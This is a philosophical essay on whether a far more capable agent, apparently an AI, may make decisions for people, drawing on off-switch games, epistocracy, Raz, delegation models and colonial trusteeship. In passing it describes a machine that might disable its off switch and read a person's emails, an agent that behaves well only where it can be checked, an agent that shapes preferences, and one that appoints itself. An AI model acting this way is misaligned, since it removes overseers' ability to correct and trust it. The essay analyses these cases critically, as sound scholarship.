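Neth accepts that a machine that ignores Alice may be acting rationally, and if its probabilities are reasonable, she is arguably better off. But he points out that whether she benefits then depends on the probabilities the machine starts with. Designers made the machine uncertain about people's preferences because they couldn't specify them correctly, and specifying the right starting probabilities is presumably just as hard. The stakes may also be much higher than a hotel bill. In an example Neth borrows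 from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a machine is confident about a plan that would stop climate change but turn the sky orange forever.

Neth adds that a machine might not value learning. An agent can rationally avoid evidence that might mislead it if it gives special weight to the worst outcomes or isn't certain it will revise its beliefs correctly. No real machine should be certain that it will, because exact belief revision is too hard to compute in general.

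Later work confirmed how much the result depends on its assumptions. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, proved that when the person sometimes errs, the machine will stay under her supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what she values, rather than making a single best guess. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reached the same result under the assumption that both players know the machine's starting probabilities, which the paper describes as unlikely in practice.

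*The Veto Variable* (2026) adds that the machine must have no other way to get the information, a condition the original researchers had also noticed. If it can learn what she wants from her emails, it may do best to disable its off switch, read them, and then decide. This is probably the most serious limit for a much more capable party, which would have many ways to learn about someone without asking.

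### When each party knows something the other does not

The off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its main example, a person asks a machine to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the machine knows which version the deletion code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

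| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always waits for her approval, she does best to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code averages −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it averages +2. That gives 1 point on average. But the machine can do better by running old code, which at worst fails harmlessly, without asking, and asking only about new code. She then knows that any code it asks about is new, and she can still refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0. The average rises to 7/4, even though the machine bypasses a perfectly rational person half the time.

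A machine may defer less to a person who has better information. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, if the person sees only the first digit of the version number, the machine always asks her. If she sees the whole number, it's best for the machine to ask about only one of the two types of code. She then decides less often, but the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3.

If the two could talk freely, they would avoid every bad combination in the first example and average 2 points, whichever of them decided. The machine could describe the code and let her decide, or she could state her version and let it decide. Garber and colleagues prove in general that once either party can communicate everything it has observed, the other can safely decide alone. Private knowledge is therefore a strong reason for the parties to talk, but it justifies giving the less capable one a decision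 right only when talking is too slow, too burdensome or too crude to convey what it knows.

Some researchers have sought deference that doesn't depend on the person's knowledge. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) rewards the machine separately for waiting and for keeping its off switch working, so that it waits even when its best estimate favours acting. The paper also proves that such obedience is logically independent of benefit to people, since a machine that always stops when told to may still do harm before anyone tells it. Benavoli and colleagues similarly give shutdown instructions absolute priority over the machine's other tasks. *The Oversight Game* (2025) doesn't rely on uncertain preferences either, and studies when people should check the machine if they can't check everything. People would keep the final say under the first two designs even if the machine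 understood them perfectly, so the reason to adopt either design must be something other than what people know.

### Guide dogs, honeyguides and detection dogs

People already let less capable parties make some decisions when those parties have useful knowledge and few ways to communicate it. A guide dog, for example, learns to refuse commands that would lead its blind handler into danger, which trainers call intelligent disobedience. The handler chooses the route and judges from the sound of traffic when to cross. If she tells the dog to go forward when a quiet electric car is coming, the dog stays where it is or blocks her way.

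A guide dog can't describe an approaching car, and a description would probably come too late anyway. Its refusal to cross tells the handler that something is wrong and keeps her off the road while she finds out what. The dog can refuse the next step but has no say in where they are going, and its veto is entirely for the handler's benefit. She has reason to heed the dog at the kerb because of what it knows about the street, but that knowledge gives her no reason to ask whether it wants to be a guide dog.

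Wild animals that help people can also withdraw their help. In parts of Africa, a small bird called the greater honeyguide leads people to wild bees' nests. The people calm the bees with smoke and open the tree with axes, and the bird eats the wax they leave behind. In *Reciprocal Signaling in Honeyguide-Human Mutualism* (2016), Claire Spottiswoode, Keith Begg and Colleen Begg tested the call that Yao honey hunters in northern Mozambique use to attract the birds, a loud trill followed by a grunt. They walked through the bush playing recordings of this call, other human sounds, or another animal. Compared with the other sounds, the Yao call raised the chance of being led by a honeyguide from about 33% to 66%, and the chance of being shown a nest from 17% to 54%.

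The bird's knowledge is therefore much more useful to people who have learned how to ask for it, and the right way to ask varies from place to place. In *Culturally Determined Interspecies Communication Between Humans and Honeyguides*, Spottiswoode and Brian Wood (2023) found that birds in Mozambique responded far more often to the Yao call than to the whistle used by Hadza hunters in Tanzania, while birds in Tanzania did the opposite. Even a party that knew far more about birds in general would have to learn the local signal.

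Useful knowledge doesn't guarantee the honeyguide a fair reward. *Mutualism and Manipulation in Hadza–Honeyguide Interactions* (Wood et al., 2014) reports that Hadza hunters often hide, bury or burn the wax, apparently to keep the bird hungry so it keeps guiding. People who need a less capable party's information have a reason to keep that party informative, which sometimes conflicts with treating it well.

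The more capable party may also distort the information it needs from the less capable one. In *Handler Beliefs Affect Scent Detection Dog Outcomes* (2011), Lisa Lit, Julie Schweitzer and Anita Oberbauer had 18 dog-and-handler teams search rooms in a church. They told the handlers that the rooms might contain drugs or explosives, and that in some rooms red paper marked the location. The rooms contained neither, but handlers reported at least one alert in 123 of 144 searches. They reported more alerts at the red paper than at places where the researchers had hidden sausage and a tennis ball to distract the dogs.

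The experiment doesn't show whether the dogs were responding to unintended cues or the handlers were seeing alerts that never happened. Either way, the alerts the handlers reported reflected what they already believed, and a court might have treated those alerts as independent evidence. The usual remedy is to test teams when neither the handler nor anyone else present knows where the scent is.

Asking people what they want carries a similar risk. If a doctor describes the drip more favourably than the injection, the patient's answer may reflect only the doctor's preference. Neth notes that the mathematical case for learning assumes that asking people a question doesn't change their preferences. A machine that aims to satisfy people might even gain by making their preferences easier to satisfy. A far more capable party would be better at this kind of influence than any dog handler, and people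 might be no more able than the dogs to notice it.

### When the superior can predict the answer

The case for asking weakens if the more capable party can predict the answer. Some evidence of how well people can do this now comes from hospitals, where relatives often have to guess what an unconscious patient would have chosen. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies in which patients who could still decide said whether they would want various treatments, while relatives or other representatives tried to predict their answers. The representatives were right 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them personally or when the two had already discussed the subject.

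In 2007, the same three researchers argued that a prediction based on what similar people say they want could be about as accurate as a relative's. This led to proposals for a "patient preference predictor", an algorithm that would estimate an unconscious patient's wishes from facts such as age, sex and diagnosis. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Brian Earp and colleagues (2024) proposed training a language model on the patient's own writing and past decisions instead. They argued that this was technically feasible but had not yet shown it to be accurate.

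If we apply the calculation from the box of letters, a relative who is right 68% of the time should defer to a conscious patient unless the patient is wrong about her own wishes at least 32% of the time. Very few people know themselves that badly, so relatives should ask whenever they can. But if a predictor were right 95% of the time, deferring to the patient would be better only if she were wrong less than 5% of the time, and someone who is frightened, in pain or confused by the options might be wrong more often than that.

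These accuracy figures measure how well a prediction matches what people say about imagined situations. Patients sometimes change their answers after a few months, and people who become disabled often value their lives more than they expected. A predictor could match every answer on a questionnaire and still be wrong about what the patient would want once she was ill. More data might reduce that error, but no one could check the prediction for a patient who never wakes up.

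People also have preferences about who decides. Nikki Ayers Hawkins and colleagues (2005), in *Micromanaging Death*, found that most of the older people they interviewed wanted their representatives to have some leeway in following their recorded wishes. If a perfect predictor predicted that a conscious patient would choose the drip but resent not being asked, it ought to ask her, even though it already knew her answer. But it would not have this reason to ask a patient who didn't mind, either.

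### Preferences that people form by choosing

A stronger reply is that sometimes there is no answer to predict until the person chooses. In *Hard Choices*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2017) considers pairs of options where neither is better, yet the two aren't exactly equal. Suppose a woman can't decide between a career in law and one in philosophy. If the two were exactly equal, an extra £500 a year in law would settle the matter, but it doesn't. Chang calls such options "on a par", and thinks the woman can give herself a reason for one by committing to it.

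A machine might still predict which career she would commit herself to. But if it enrolled her in law school based on that prediction, she wouldn't have committed herself to anything, and on Chang's view she would lack the reason that would have made law the right choice for her.

A machine could easily mistake a person's hesitation for error. Benavoli and colleagues prove that someone forced to choose between options she can't compare will look irrational, since she may pick one today and the other tomorrow. The machine would conclude that her answers were unreliable and have less reason to defer to her, even though these are the choices that are most hers to make. This matters in practice because developers commonly train language models on choices between two answers, without letting the people choosing say that neither is better. Benavoli and colleagues want machines to be able to represent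 that people can't compare some options.

Psychologists have found some evidence that choosing changes what people want. Tali Sharot, Cristina Velasquez and Raymond Dolan (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, asked people to rate holiday destinations and then choose between pairs of them that supposedly flashed on a screen too briefly to read. The screen showed meaningless symbols, and the researchers told people afterwards which destination they had "chosen". People then rated that destination higher than before, but not when they believed a computer had made the choice.

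The holidays were imaginary and the changes small, so the experiment doesn't show how far the effect extends to careers or medical treatment. It does support the idea that people can value something more because they chose it. They would lose that added value if a more capable agent just gave them what it predicted they would want. But the participants hadn't really chosen anything, so such an agent might produce the same satisfaction by pretending to ask people and then telling them they had picked the option it preferred. If that would still wrong them, the reason can't be that the agent failed to learn something they knew.

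## Why knowing better does not settle who may decide

Suppose a more capable agent could tell which policies would leave a city's people healthier, richer and more satisfied by their own standards, without needing a second opinion or having to ask them what they wanted. Many people would conclude that it should govern the city. Philosophers have defended that conclusion for more than two thousand years, usually with human rulers in mind.

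### The case for rule by the wise

In the sixth book of *The Republic*, Plato compares a city to a ship. Its captain is taller and stronger than the crew, but he is slightly deaf, short-sighted and knows little about navigation. The sailors quarrel over who should steer, and each claims a right to the helm though none has learned to navigate. The true pilot has to study the winds and the sky, so they call him a star-gazer and a good-for-nothing. Plato thought cities treat philosophers the same way. He would entrust the state only to people with great natural gifts and years of education.

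Plato's comparison of ruling to piloting a ship works because everyone aboard wants the ship to arrive. But a pilot can know how to reach Athens without knowing whether the passengers should go there. Plato answers that philosophers know both what is good and how to achieve it. Philosophers would then be claiming much more than a pilot does, and the people they would rule have no obvious way to check that claim.

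In *Considerations on Representative Government*, Mill wanted nearly every adult to have a vote and the better educated to have two or more. He imagines two people who disagree. If the matter concerns only one of them, that person may follow his own opinion, however much wiser the other is. If it concerns both equally, one has to give way, and Mill thinks it more unjust for the wiser person to yield than for the other to. In national affairs nobody has to give way completely, because everyone's opinion can count, with some counting for more.

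Mill admitted that no one can tell which of two individuals is wiser, and thought that even comparisons between large groups would be approximate. He rejected wealth as a test, preferring skilled occupations, university degrees and examinations that the poorest person could sit. He also insisted that the educated must never have enough extra votes to outweigh everyone else, or they would pass laws for their own benefit.

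That limit can make decisions less accurate. If only accuracy mattered, the specialist examining a swollen knee should overrule five of her trainees, but under Mill's limit she could have at most four votes to their five. Mill accepted this loss because he thought people with complete power no longer need to persuade anyone and soon stop listening. He thought people develop best when they are "strong enough to make reason prevail, but not strong enough to prevail against reason." A far more capable agent with all the votes would have the complete power Mill warned against.

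The philosopher Jason Brennan would restrict voting to citizens who can demonstrate competence, perhaps by passing an exam on basic social science and the candidates. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011), he describes a jury that ignores the evidence, another that relies on conspiracy theories, and a third that convicts a man for being a Muslim. He argues that none of these verdicts binds the defendant, even a guilty one. His competence principle forbids anyone to impose a high-stakes decision by force unless competent and reasonable people made it in a competent and reasonable way. He applies the principle to voters because elections also impose high-stakes decisions by force. *Against Democracy* (2016) also considers milder forms of epistocracy, including a council of knowledgeable citizens that could veto laws but not make them.

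### What would make the expert boss

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the political philosopher David Estlund breaks the case for epistocracy into three claims: some political decisions really are better than others, some people know better than others which ones these are, and their knowledge gives them a right to rule. He accepts the first two, and thinks people can have equal moral status and deserve equal respect even if some have better political judgment. He rejects the third, asking, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

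A doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so its authority needs some other basis, and Estlund thinks expertise alone can't provide one. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), a reply to the economist Bryan Caplan, he considers the principle that whoever knows best may make and enforce the laws. If that were true, Catholics would have a right to rule whenever Catholicism was correct, and if they were powerful enough, they could do so without convincing anyone else that it was. Estlund says the argument is no better for economists.

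Estlund proposes that no one has authority over others without a justification acceptable to all qualified points of view. Crazy and vicious views don't qualify, so a racist's objection to political equality doesn't count. Many views qualify even though they are mistaken. An atheist could therefore refuse to be ruled on the basis of Catholic doctrine even if the Pope really did know God's will. Estlund suspects that any claim that some citizens are politically wiser than the rest would fail this test.

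The hardest case for Estlund is Mill's argument that educated people should have more votes. It seems to follow from something Estlund accepts, that a well-educated population tends to govern itself better than a badly educated one. But the educated group might also share a bias that does more harm than its education does good. Even if someone adjusted the group to have the right proportions of each race, class and gender, a sceptic could still suspect that it contains too many racists, or has some distortion no one has thought of. The sceptic might be wrong, but Estlund thinks the history of privileged electorates makes the suspicion reasonable. In the American South, for example, literacy tests kept many poor Black citizens from voting, so the electorate lacked their perspective on one of the region's worst injustices.

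Someone could reasonably object to equal voting too. Estlund replies that people who lose one vote under majority rule may win the next, whereas unequal voting also places some people permanently under others, and this further subordination needs its own justification. He doesn't think fairness alone explains why democratic decisions bind anyone, because flipping a coin would be just as fair. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009), he compares democracy to a jury trial. A jailer who is sure that a convicted prisoner is innocent should still not free him, even if the jailer is right. The verdict binds the jailer partly because trials are fairly reliable and everyone can see that they are. On this view, a decision procedure needs some tendency to get things right, but being the most accurate procedure doesn't automatically justify its use.

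Estlund's argument depends heavily on which doubts count as reasonable, and he gives no general account of that. A long public record could make some doubts unreasonable. If an agent had predicted floods better than every human forecaster for twenty years, a resident who dismissed its warnings would have a weak case. But that record wouldn't establish how much farmland to flood to save a town, which people disagree about even when they agree on the forecast. Suspicion of an unidentified bias is also stronger against a new kind of mind than against graduates, who at least resemble the people they would govern.

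### Whether incompetent rule wrongs the governed

Brennan replies that epistocrats only have to show that incompetent people shouldn't be bosses, not that experts should be. He imagines a doctor who lets a witch doctor choose a patient's drug by reading letters in alphabet soup. The patient can complain even if the soup happens to spell the right drug. Brennan thinks citizens have the same complaint against careless voters, and so do children and foreign residents, who must live under the result without having voted. So giving a share of power to someone who will use it badly can wrong third parties.

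Brennan accepts, for the sake of argument, that a voting exam would fail Estlund's test, but he points out that a minimum voting age fails it too. Some seventeen-year-olds are more competent than many adults, and a reasonable person could suspect adult voters of leaving too much debt to the young. Most people consider this a small injustice or none. Brennan thinks an exam would be about as unjust as a voting age, and that universal suffrage is worse because it resembles enforcing the verdicts of incompetent juries. He admits that parties might capture the exam to exclude their opponents and that nobody knows whether policy would improve, so he suggests trying it in one American state first.

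Brennan's comparison leaves out an important difference. A seventeen-year-old gets the vote when she turns eighteen, and no one can stop her, but someone who fails an exam has to satisfy examiners appointed by a government that was elected by the people who passed. Brennan answers that almost anyone could qualify with enough effort, but this is true only if the examiners are honest.

His principle also gives only limited support to rule by a vastly superior agent, because it sets a minimum standard of competence. A competent jury keeps the right to give its verdict even if a more capable jury is available. Likewise, people who govern themselves competently could keep their power however far another agent surpassed them. The minimum might rise as better methods become available, though. A surgeon who used the methods of 1850 today would be negligent, because safer ones now exist. Similarly,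 if people could see that an agent made some dangerous decisions far better than they did, ignoring it might be negligent. They could meet that objection by consulting the agent and still making the decision themselves.

### Raz's two conditions

Joseph Raz's theory of authority doesn't ask whether every reasonable person could accept the expert's status. He called it the service conception, because it holds that an authority's job is to help people do what they already have reason to do. In its later form, which Raz (2006), in *The Problem of Authority*, defended and revised, it sets two main conditions for one agent to have authority over another:

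1. The subject would conform better to the reasons that already apply to her if she intended to follow the authority's directives than if she didn't.
2. The matter is one on which it is better to conform to those reasons than to decide for oneself.

Raz called the first the normal justification thesis and the second the independence condition. Under these two conditions, an agent can have authority over one person but not another, or on one subject but not another. An expert pharmacologist, for example, may have less reason than her neighbour to obey the government on drug safety.

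Meeting the first condition doesn't depend only on knowing more. A government needs no special insight to make everyone drive on the left, but drivers do much better by following its rule than by each choosing a side. And a brilliant adviser with aims of his own might lead a client further from what she has reason to do than her own mediocre judgement would.

Stephen Darwall objected that even good guidance doesn't give the guide a right to demand obedience. An investor might save more sensibly if she always obeyed a financial planner, but she wouldn't wrong him by ignoring him. Raz answered that he never meant the first condition to be sufficient by itself. Scott Hershovitz, in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, argues that this condition also fails to capture when a democracy is legitimate. For one thing, a democratic law is supposed to bind all citizens alike, but under Raz's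 test the best-informed might not be bound.

A far more capable agent that cared about people's reasons could meet the first condition on many matters. For example, if it decided when to release water from a dam, the towns downstream would probably flood less often. The second condition would still exclude it from many decisions, such as whom to marry, which religion to practise, or which of two careers to pursue. But some matters are harder to classify. After a flood, the agent might treat rebuilding a town as an engineering problem, while the residents wanted to decide for themselves even if that made the town somewhat less safe. If the agent could settle that disagreement too, the second condition would protect very little.

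The governed also need some way to tell whether the first condition holds. Daniel Viehoff, in *Authority and Expertise*, argues that an expert's authority depends on making up for the subject's own unreliability. It fails if obeying the expert brings back very similar problems. For example, suppose that a woman is right about investments 60% of the time. One adviser is right 95% of the time. Another profits from her mistakes and is right only 10% of the time. If she could be certain which was which, obeying the honest one would raise her accuracy by 35 points. But if she is no better at choosing advisers than at choosing investments, her accuracy will be

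$$0.6\times 0.95+0.4\times 0.10=0.61$$

Almost all the benefit disappears, though the good adviser is as good as ever.

People could start by checking the agent on questions whose answers come quickly, such as tomorrow's river level. But if the agent knew which of its decisions they could check, it might behave well only on those. They could also let some towns follow the agent while others didn't, and compare the results using measures the residents chose beforehand. That could take decades for policies with slow effects. Estlund notes that someone can always say an arrangement's long-run benefits haven't arrived yet, and he uses this to explain how a person can accept that a system is superior while disliking its results so far. A far more capable agent could use the same argument to excuse any number of bad years. A second agent could inspect the first, but its approval would mean little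 if both had learned the same mistakes.

When the capability gap is very large, these checks give much stronger support to narrow directives that people can reverse than to sweeping ones they can't. The agent might satisfy Raz's first condition without anyone being able to tell, but people who can't tell a good authority from a bad one can't reliably benefit from obeying one.

### Delegation and an agent's wider reach

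People can also choose to hand over decisions, as a patient does when she agrees to surgery. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) works out when someone should do this with an AI system. The answer depends on how accurate the system's beliefs are, how closely its values match the person's, and its reach, meaning the problems and options open to it.

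They begin with an agent that shares her values and faces the same choices. An earlier theorem by Kevin Dorst and colleagues implies that she should be willing to delegate every possible decision to it only if she totally trusts it. For any quantity *X*, such as the profit from a plan, and any threshold *t*, this means that

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[X \mid \mathbb{E}(X)\ge t]\ge t$$

where 𝔼 with the subscript π is her expectation and 𝔼 alone is the agent's. If she learns that the agent expects a plan to earn at least £100, she must then expect at least £100 as well. If their values may differ, she must also end up agreeing with its preferences once she learns what it believes and wants. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that delegating everything requires nearly perfect alignment.

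Delegating one kind of decision requires much less. In one of their examples, a woman thinks the chance of rain is 50%, and someone will offer her a bet that pays £1 if it rains. The agent will put the chance at either 60% or 40%, and she believes that it always rains when the agent's estimate is 60% and never when it is 40%. If the bet costs 55p, she would refuse it herself. The agent will buy the bet only when it is going to rain. The agent is too cautious, since it would refuse a winning bet at 90p, but she never does worse by letting it choose.

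A difference in values can also outweigh the benefit of better information. Alice may open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8 points, or leave it and get nothing. Opening it gives her 2 points on average. Bob can rule out one of the numbers that isn't in the box before deciding. If he wanted what Alice wants, letting him decide would raise her average to 2.33. But opening the box gives him either 4 points more than her or 3 points fewer, with equal probability. Alice would then average 1.92 points if Bob decided, less than the 2 she gets by opening the box herself, so she should keep the decision.

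Access to more options can matter even when two agents have the same beliefs and values. In another example, Alice has access to three boxes, worth 2, 0 and −1.67 points on average. Bob has access to those and two more, worth 2.5 and 5. Both refuse the box with the negative average. If every available box is equally likely to come up, Alice averages 0.67 points per decision and Bob averages 1.9. She would gain by delegating to him even if he kept one point per decision.

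Herrmann and colleagues warn that wider reach can also make things much worse. Anyone can refuse one of their boxes and lose nothing, but that safety might disappear if a trade ministry handed its negotiations to an AI agent. The agent might find deals that no human team would have had time to discover. It might also draw the country into exchanges with other countries' agents in which doing nothing for an hour is harmful. The ministry's experience with slower talks would then be a poor guide to how well the agent would do.

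This complicates Raz's first condition, which compares how well people conform to their reasons with and without the authority. An agent could build a dam that is the only threat to a town, then organise a flawless evacuation. The residents would have excellent reason to follow its instructions that day, but they would still need to compare the whole arrangement with one in which nobody had built the dam.

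The delegation model also assumes that the person handing over the decision is free to keep it, and it measures success by her values. A favourable result gives her a reason to appoint the agent, but it doesn't entitle the agent to appoint itself. It also doesn't settle what to do when a million people with different values would have to appoint the agent together. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that people could learn by trial and error which decisions to delegate, but note that this becomes less useful as the stakes rise.

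### Colonial trusteeship

European empires governed hundreds of millions of people, claiming to know better. Mill defended this in *On Liberty* in 1859 as an exception to his principle that society may restrict an adult's freedom only to prevent harm to others. He thought despotism was a legitimate way to govern "barbarians" if it aimed to improve them and succeeded. He had worked for 35 years for the East India Company, which had ruled much of India.

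Mill insisted that among his fellow citizens no one can tell which of two people is wiser, that anyone may sit the examination, and that the educated must never outvote the rest. He gave colonial subjects none of these protections. Indians had no examination to prove themselves fit to govern, and no limit on British power depended on their votes.

The claims of incapacity were false. Indians had run large states, courts and tax systems long before the Company conquered them, and peoples across Africa, Asia and the Pacific had governed themselves for centuries. European armies and factories made conquest possible, but they were not evidence that the colonisers were better judges of how other people should live. The colonisers also gained land, labour and trade by concluding that their subjects weren't ready for freedom.

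After the First World War, the victors wrote guardianship into international law. Article 22 of the Covenant of the League of Nations described the inhabitants of territories taken from Germany and the Ottoman Empire as "not yet able to stand by themselves" and made their welfare "a sacred trust of civilisation". "Advanced nations" would govern these territories under mandates.

| Class | Main territories | Terms |
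|---|---|---|
| A | Iraq, Syria, Lebanon, Palestine and Transjordan | Provisional recognition as independent nations, with a foreign power giving advice and assistance until they could stand alone. Their wishes were to be a principal consideration in the choice of that power. |
| B | Tanganyika, Ruanda-Urundi, Cameroon and Togoland | Direct foreign administration, with a duty to allow freedom of conscience and religion and to prohibit abuses such as the slave trade. |
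| C | South West Africa, Western Samoa, New Guinea, Nauru and other Pacific islands | Administration under the foreign power's own laws, as an integral part of its territory. |

The classes were supposed to reflect stages of development, but no one had measured the abilities of the people in them. The reasons Article 22 gave for the third class included small populations, remoteness and a common border with the ruling power, none of which has anything to do with whether people can govern themselves.

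In July 1919, the General Syrian Congress, an assembly of Arab delegates, protested against Article 22 of the League of Nations Covenant. The Congress said that Syrians were no less developed than the Bulgarians, Serbs, Greeks and Romanians had been when they became independent. It asked for full independence and rejected French assistance. An American commission that toured the region also reported strong opposition to France. The Syrians had been promised that their wishes would matter, but they had no veto, and French troops marched into Damascus in July 1920.

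No one required the guardians to prove their own competence, either. In November 1918, New Zealand's military administration in Western Samoa let a ship carrying influenza dock without quarantine, and about a fifth of the population died. Nearby American Samoa kept infected ships out and had no deaths from the epidemic. New Zealand still received the mandate for Western Samoa.

The League did provide some supervision. The ruling powers had to send annual reports to a commission in Geneva, and inhabitants could petition it. But the commission had no power to remove a government. It also didn't inspect the territories, and petitions reached it through the government the inhabitants were complaining about, so it depended on the ruling powers for much of its evidence about them.

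Article 22 also set no date for the guardianship to end. South Africa, which held the mandate for South West Africa, refused to give up the territory after the League dissolved in 1946. The UN General Assembly terminated the mandate in 1966, and the International Court of Justice declared South Africa's presence illegal in 1971. The territory became independent as Namibia in 1990.

A guardian can also cause the unpreparedness it cites as its reason for staying. Belgium provided so little higher education in the Congo that the country had at most a few dozen university graduates when it became independent in June 1960. That December, the UN General Assembly declared that inadequate political, economic, social or educational preparedness "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence." Eighty-nine states voted in favour, none voted against, and nine abstained, including Belgium,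 Britain, France, Portugal and South Africa.

Under the declaration, a colonial power could not use a new state's shortage of trained administrators as a reason to keep control, even if the shortage was real. A country with too few engineers could hire some or ask for help while governing itself.

Despite this history, some claims to superior capability may be true. A machine might judge, predict and act far better than people do. But the people it governed would have the same difficulty as the Syrians if it also chose the test of their competence, judged the results and decided when they were ready to govern themselves. Someone who gains nothing from the guardianship should measure the gap in capability and examine the performance of both guardian and ward. If the gap is very large, perhaps no one independent of the more capable party could measure it. The governed would then need a way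 to end the arrangement without first proving that they are capable.

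## Whether standing or a distinctive way of life is a reason to share

Some philosophers think people's claim to a say in decisions doesn't depend on proving how capable they are. They base that claim either on standing, meaning an equal place in the moral community, or on the value of the less capable party's own way of life.

Standing or a distinctive way of life might support something less than sharing decisions. In a good zoo, the animals have space, company, interesting food and excellent vets, and the keepers may care about their welfare for its own sake, but the keepers still decide everything. If a perfectly run zoo would satisfy one of these reasons, then it is a reason to protect the less capable party rather than to give it a decision right.

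### Equality as a threshold

People differ in every natural ability, so it is hard to say what makes them equals. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) answered by comparing them to the points inside a circle, which have different positions but are all equally inside it. He called being inside the circle a range property, meaning a property that everyone above a threshold has equally, however far above it they are.

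For people, the range property is what Rawls called moral personality. It has two parts, the capacity to form a view of one's own good and the capacity for a sense of justice, which is a normally effective desire to apply fair principles and act on them. Anyone who has both capacities to a minimum degree has a claim to equal basic liberties. Someone with an exceptional sense of justice might make a better judge and receive the benefits of that office, but she gets no extra liberty. Infants qualify because the capacities don't have to be developed. Rawls thought people owe animals compassion and humanity, but probably not strict justice.

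He also explained why so many people assume that rights must vary with ability. If the goal is to maximise something, such as satisfaction, there is a reason to give more rights to whoever produces more of it. His own theory has no such goal, and its rule is that "those who can give justice are owed justice." He admitted he had not strictly argued for this.

A zoo could not satisfy Rawls's principle, because the liberties the principle protects include deciding how to live and taking part in politics. But Rawls defends equal political power less firmly than the other liberties. He allows that Mill's proposal to give wiser people extra votes could be just if the state were like a ship whose passengers cared mainly about their other freedoms. Standing therefore gives people a stronger claim to run their own lives than to have an equal vote.

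### Arneson's objection and Carter's reply

In *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?* (1999), the philosopher Richard Arneson doubted that any threshold could give everyone above it equal status. He imagined a view on which height determines moral status and everyone over six feet is a first-class citizen. If being taller is better, why would it stop being better at six feet? People also vary in how strongly they want to be fair and in how well they can work out what fairness requires. If those traits give people their status, having more of them should apparently give people more status.

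This objection is separate from the question of where to draw the line. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* discusses the complaint that a tiny difference in ability shouldn't make a huge difference in status. Arneson accepts that a thick line would help, with definite persons above it, definite non-persons below it and "near-persons" in between. But a thick line doesn't explain why the large differences among definite persons don't matter. Floris (2023), in *Contingency arbitrariness and the basis of moral equality*, calls this problem the variations objection. A far more capable agent would be more likely to raise the variations objection, since it could agree that people are above the line and still claim a higher status for itself.

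Kant's followers might answer that some capacities, such as the capacity to set goals for oneself, don't come in degrees. Arneson replies by imagining a creature that chooses a goal only three times in its life, once a decade, and always chooses to eat lunch. It can set goals, but that hardly makes it a person. The capacity that matters seems to be choosing sensible goals at a reasonable pace while responding to complicated reasons, and some people are better at that than others.

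The political philosopher Ian Carter accepts that these differences are real, but argues in *Basic Equality Revisited* (2021) that respect requires people not to act on them. On his view, once someone's basic capacities as an agent are above a minimum, others should not treat her according to how far above it she is. He calls this opacity respect. A polling clerk does roughly this when he checks that each voter is on the register and gives the same ballot paper to a judge and to someone who picks candidates by their star signs.

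Christopher Nathan objected that opacity respect could rule out the everyday judgements people make about each other. In *Opacity Respect, Bureaucracy and Philanthropy* (2019), Carter replies by separating two versions of the view. In the first, only the state owes citizens opacity respect. In the second, individuals also owe it to each other, but only for the most basic capacities, while the state must also ignore some less basic ones.

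A far more capable agent that made public decisions would be in the state's position. It might learn how well everyone reasons without trying to, but that alone would not breach the duty, which concerns how it uses such assessments. If it claimed the right to rule because it reasons better than people do, it would be doing what Carter forbids. So his view rules out the zoo, while a duty of care alone does not.

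But opacity respect protects only those above the minimum, and someone has to decide what the minimum is. In *Paternalism in the Age of Cognitive Enhancement*, Daniel Wikler (2009) considered what would happen if most people became much more intelligent. They might redesign contracts, finance and medicine to suit themselves, so that managing an ordinary life required their level of intelligence. Someone with today's average intelligence would then count as incompetent, though her abilities had not changed. A more capable agent that could both complicate the world and set the minimum could lower anyone's standing without admitting that standing depends on ability.

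### Whether anyone could stand above people

Some philosophers accept the conclusion that Carter and Rawls try to avoid. Shelly Kagan (2019), in *How to Count Animals, More or Less*, argues that moral status rises with psychological capacity, so a person's pain matters more than a similar pain in a mouse. He accepts that beings with much greater capacities than ours would have a higher status. For practical purposes he prefers a few broad levels, because no one could measure each individual precisely. Ordinary adults would then share a level, but a far superior being could still be above it.

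Another option is to ignore status and count interests. Arneson discusses Peter Singer's view that similar interests matter equally, whoever has them. On this view, a rat's toothache counts as much as an equally painful toothache in a child. The less capable party's pain is therefore not discounted, but Arneson points out that the view may reintroduce inequality. If richer interests count for more, a genius may have a stronger claim than an average person, and a being with a far richer mental life might have a stronger claim than either.

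A good zoo could also give its animals' interests equal consideration without giving them a say in decisions. Kirby (2018) argues that philosophers who call people equals should specify whether they mean equal worth or equal authority. An agent could believe that every person's life matters as much as its own and still think that it should make all the decisions. It could also believe that its own life matters more without concluding that it should have more authority. Christiano (2014) describes moral status as what qualifies a being for advantages, which include both goods and powers. A being might deserve more goods without deserving any power over others.

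In 2009, Jeff McMahan and Allen Buchanan took opposite sides on whether enhanced humans could have a higher moral status than ordinary ones. In *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, McMahan took the possibility seriously, because if a difference in psychological capacities places people above animals, a comparable difference might place other beings above people. Buchanan argued in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* that personhood is more like a threshold. On the kind of view he favours, persons have their status because they can give each other reasons and hold each other accountable, and being much better at this does not raise a person's status.

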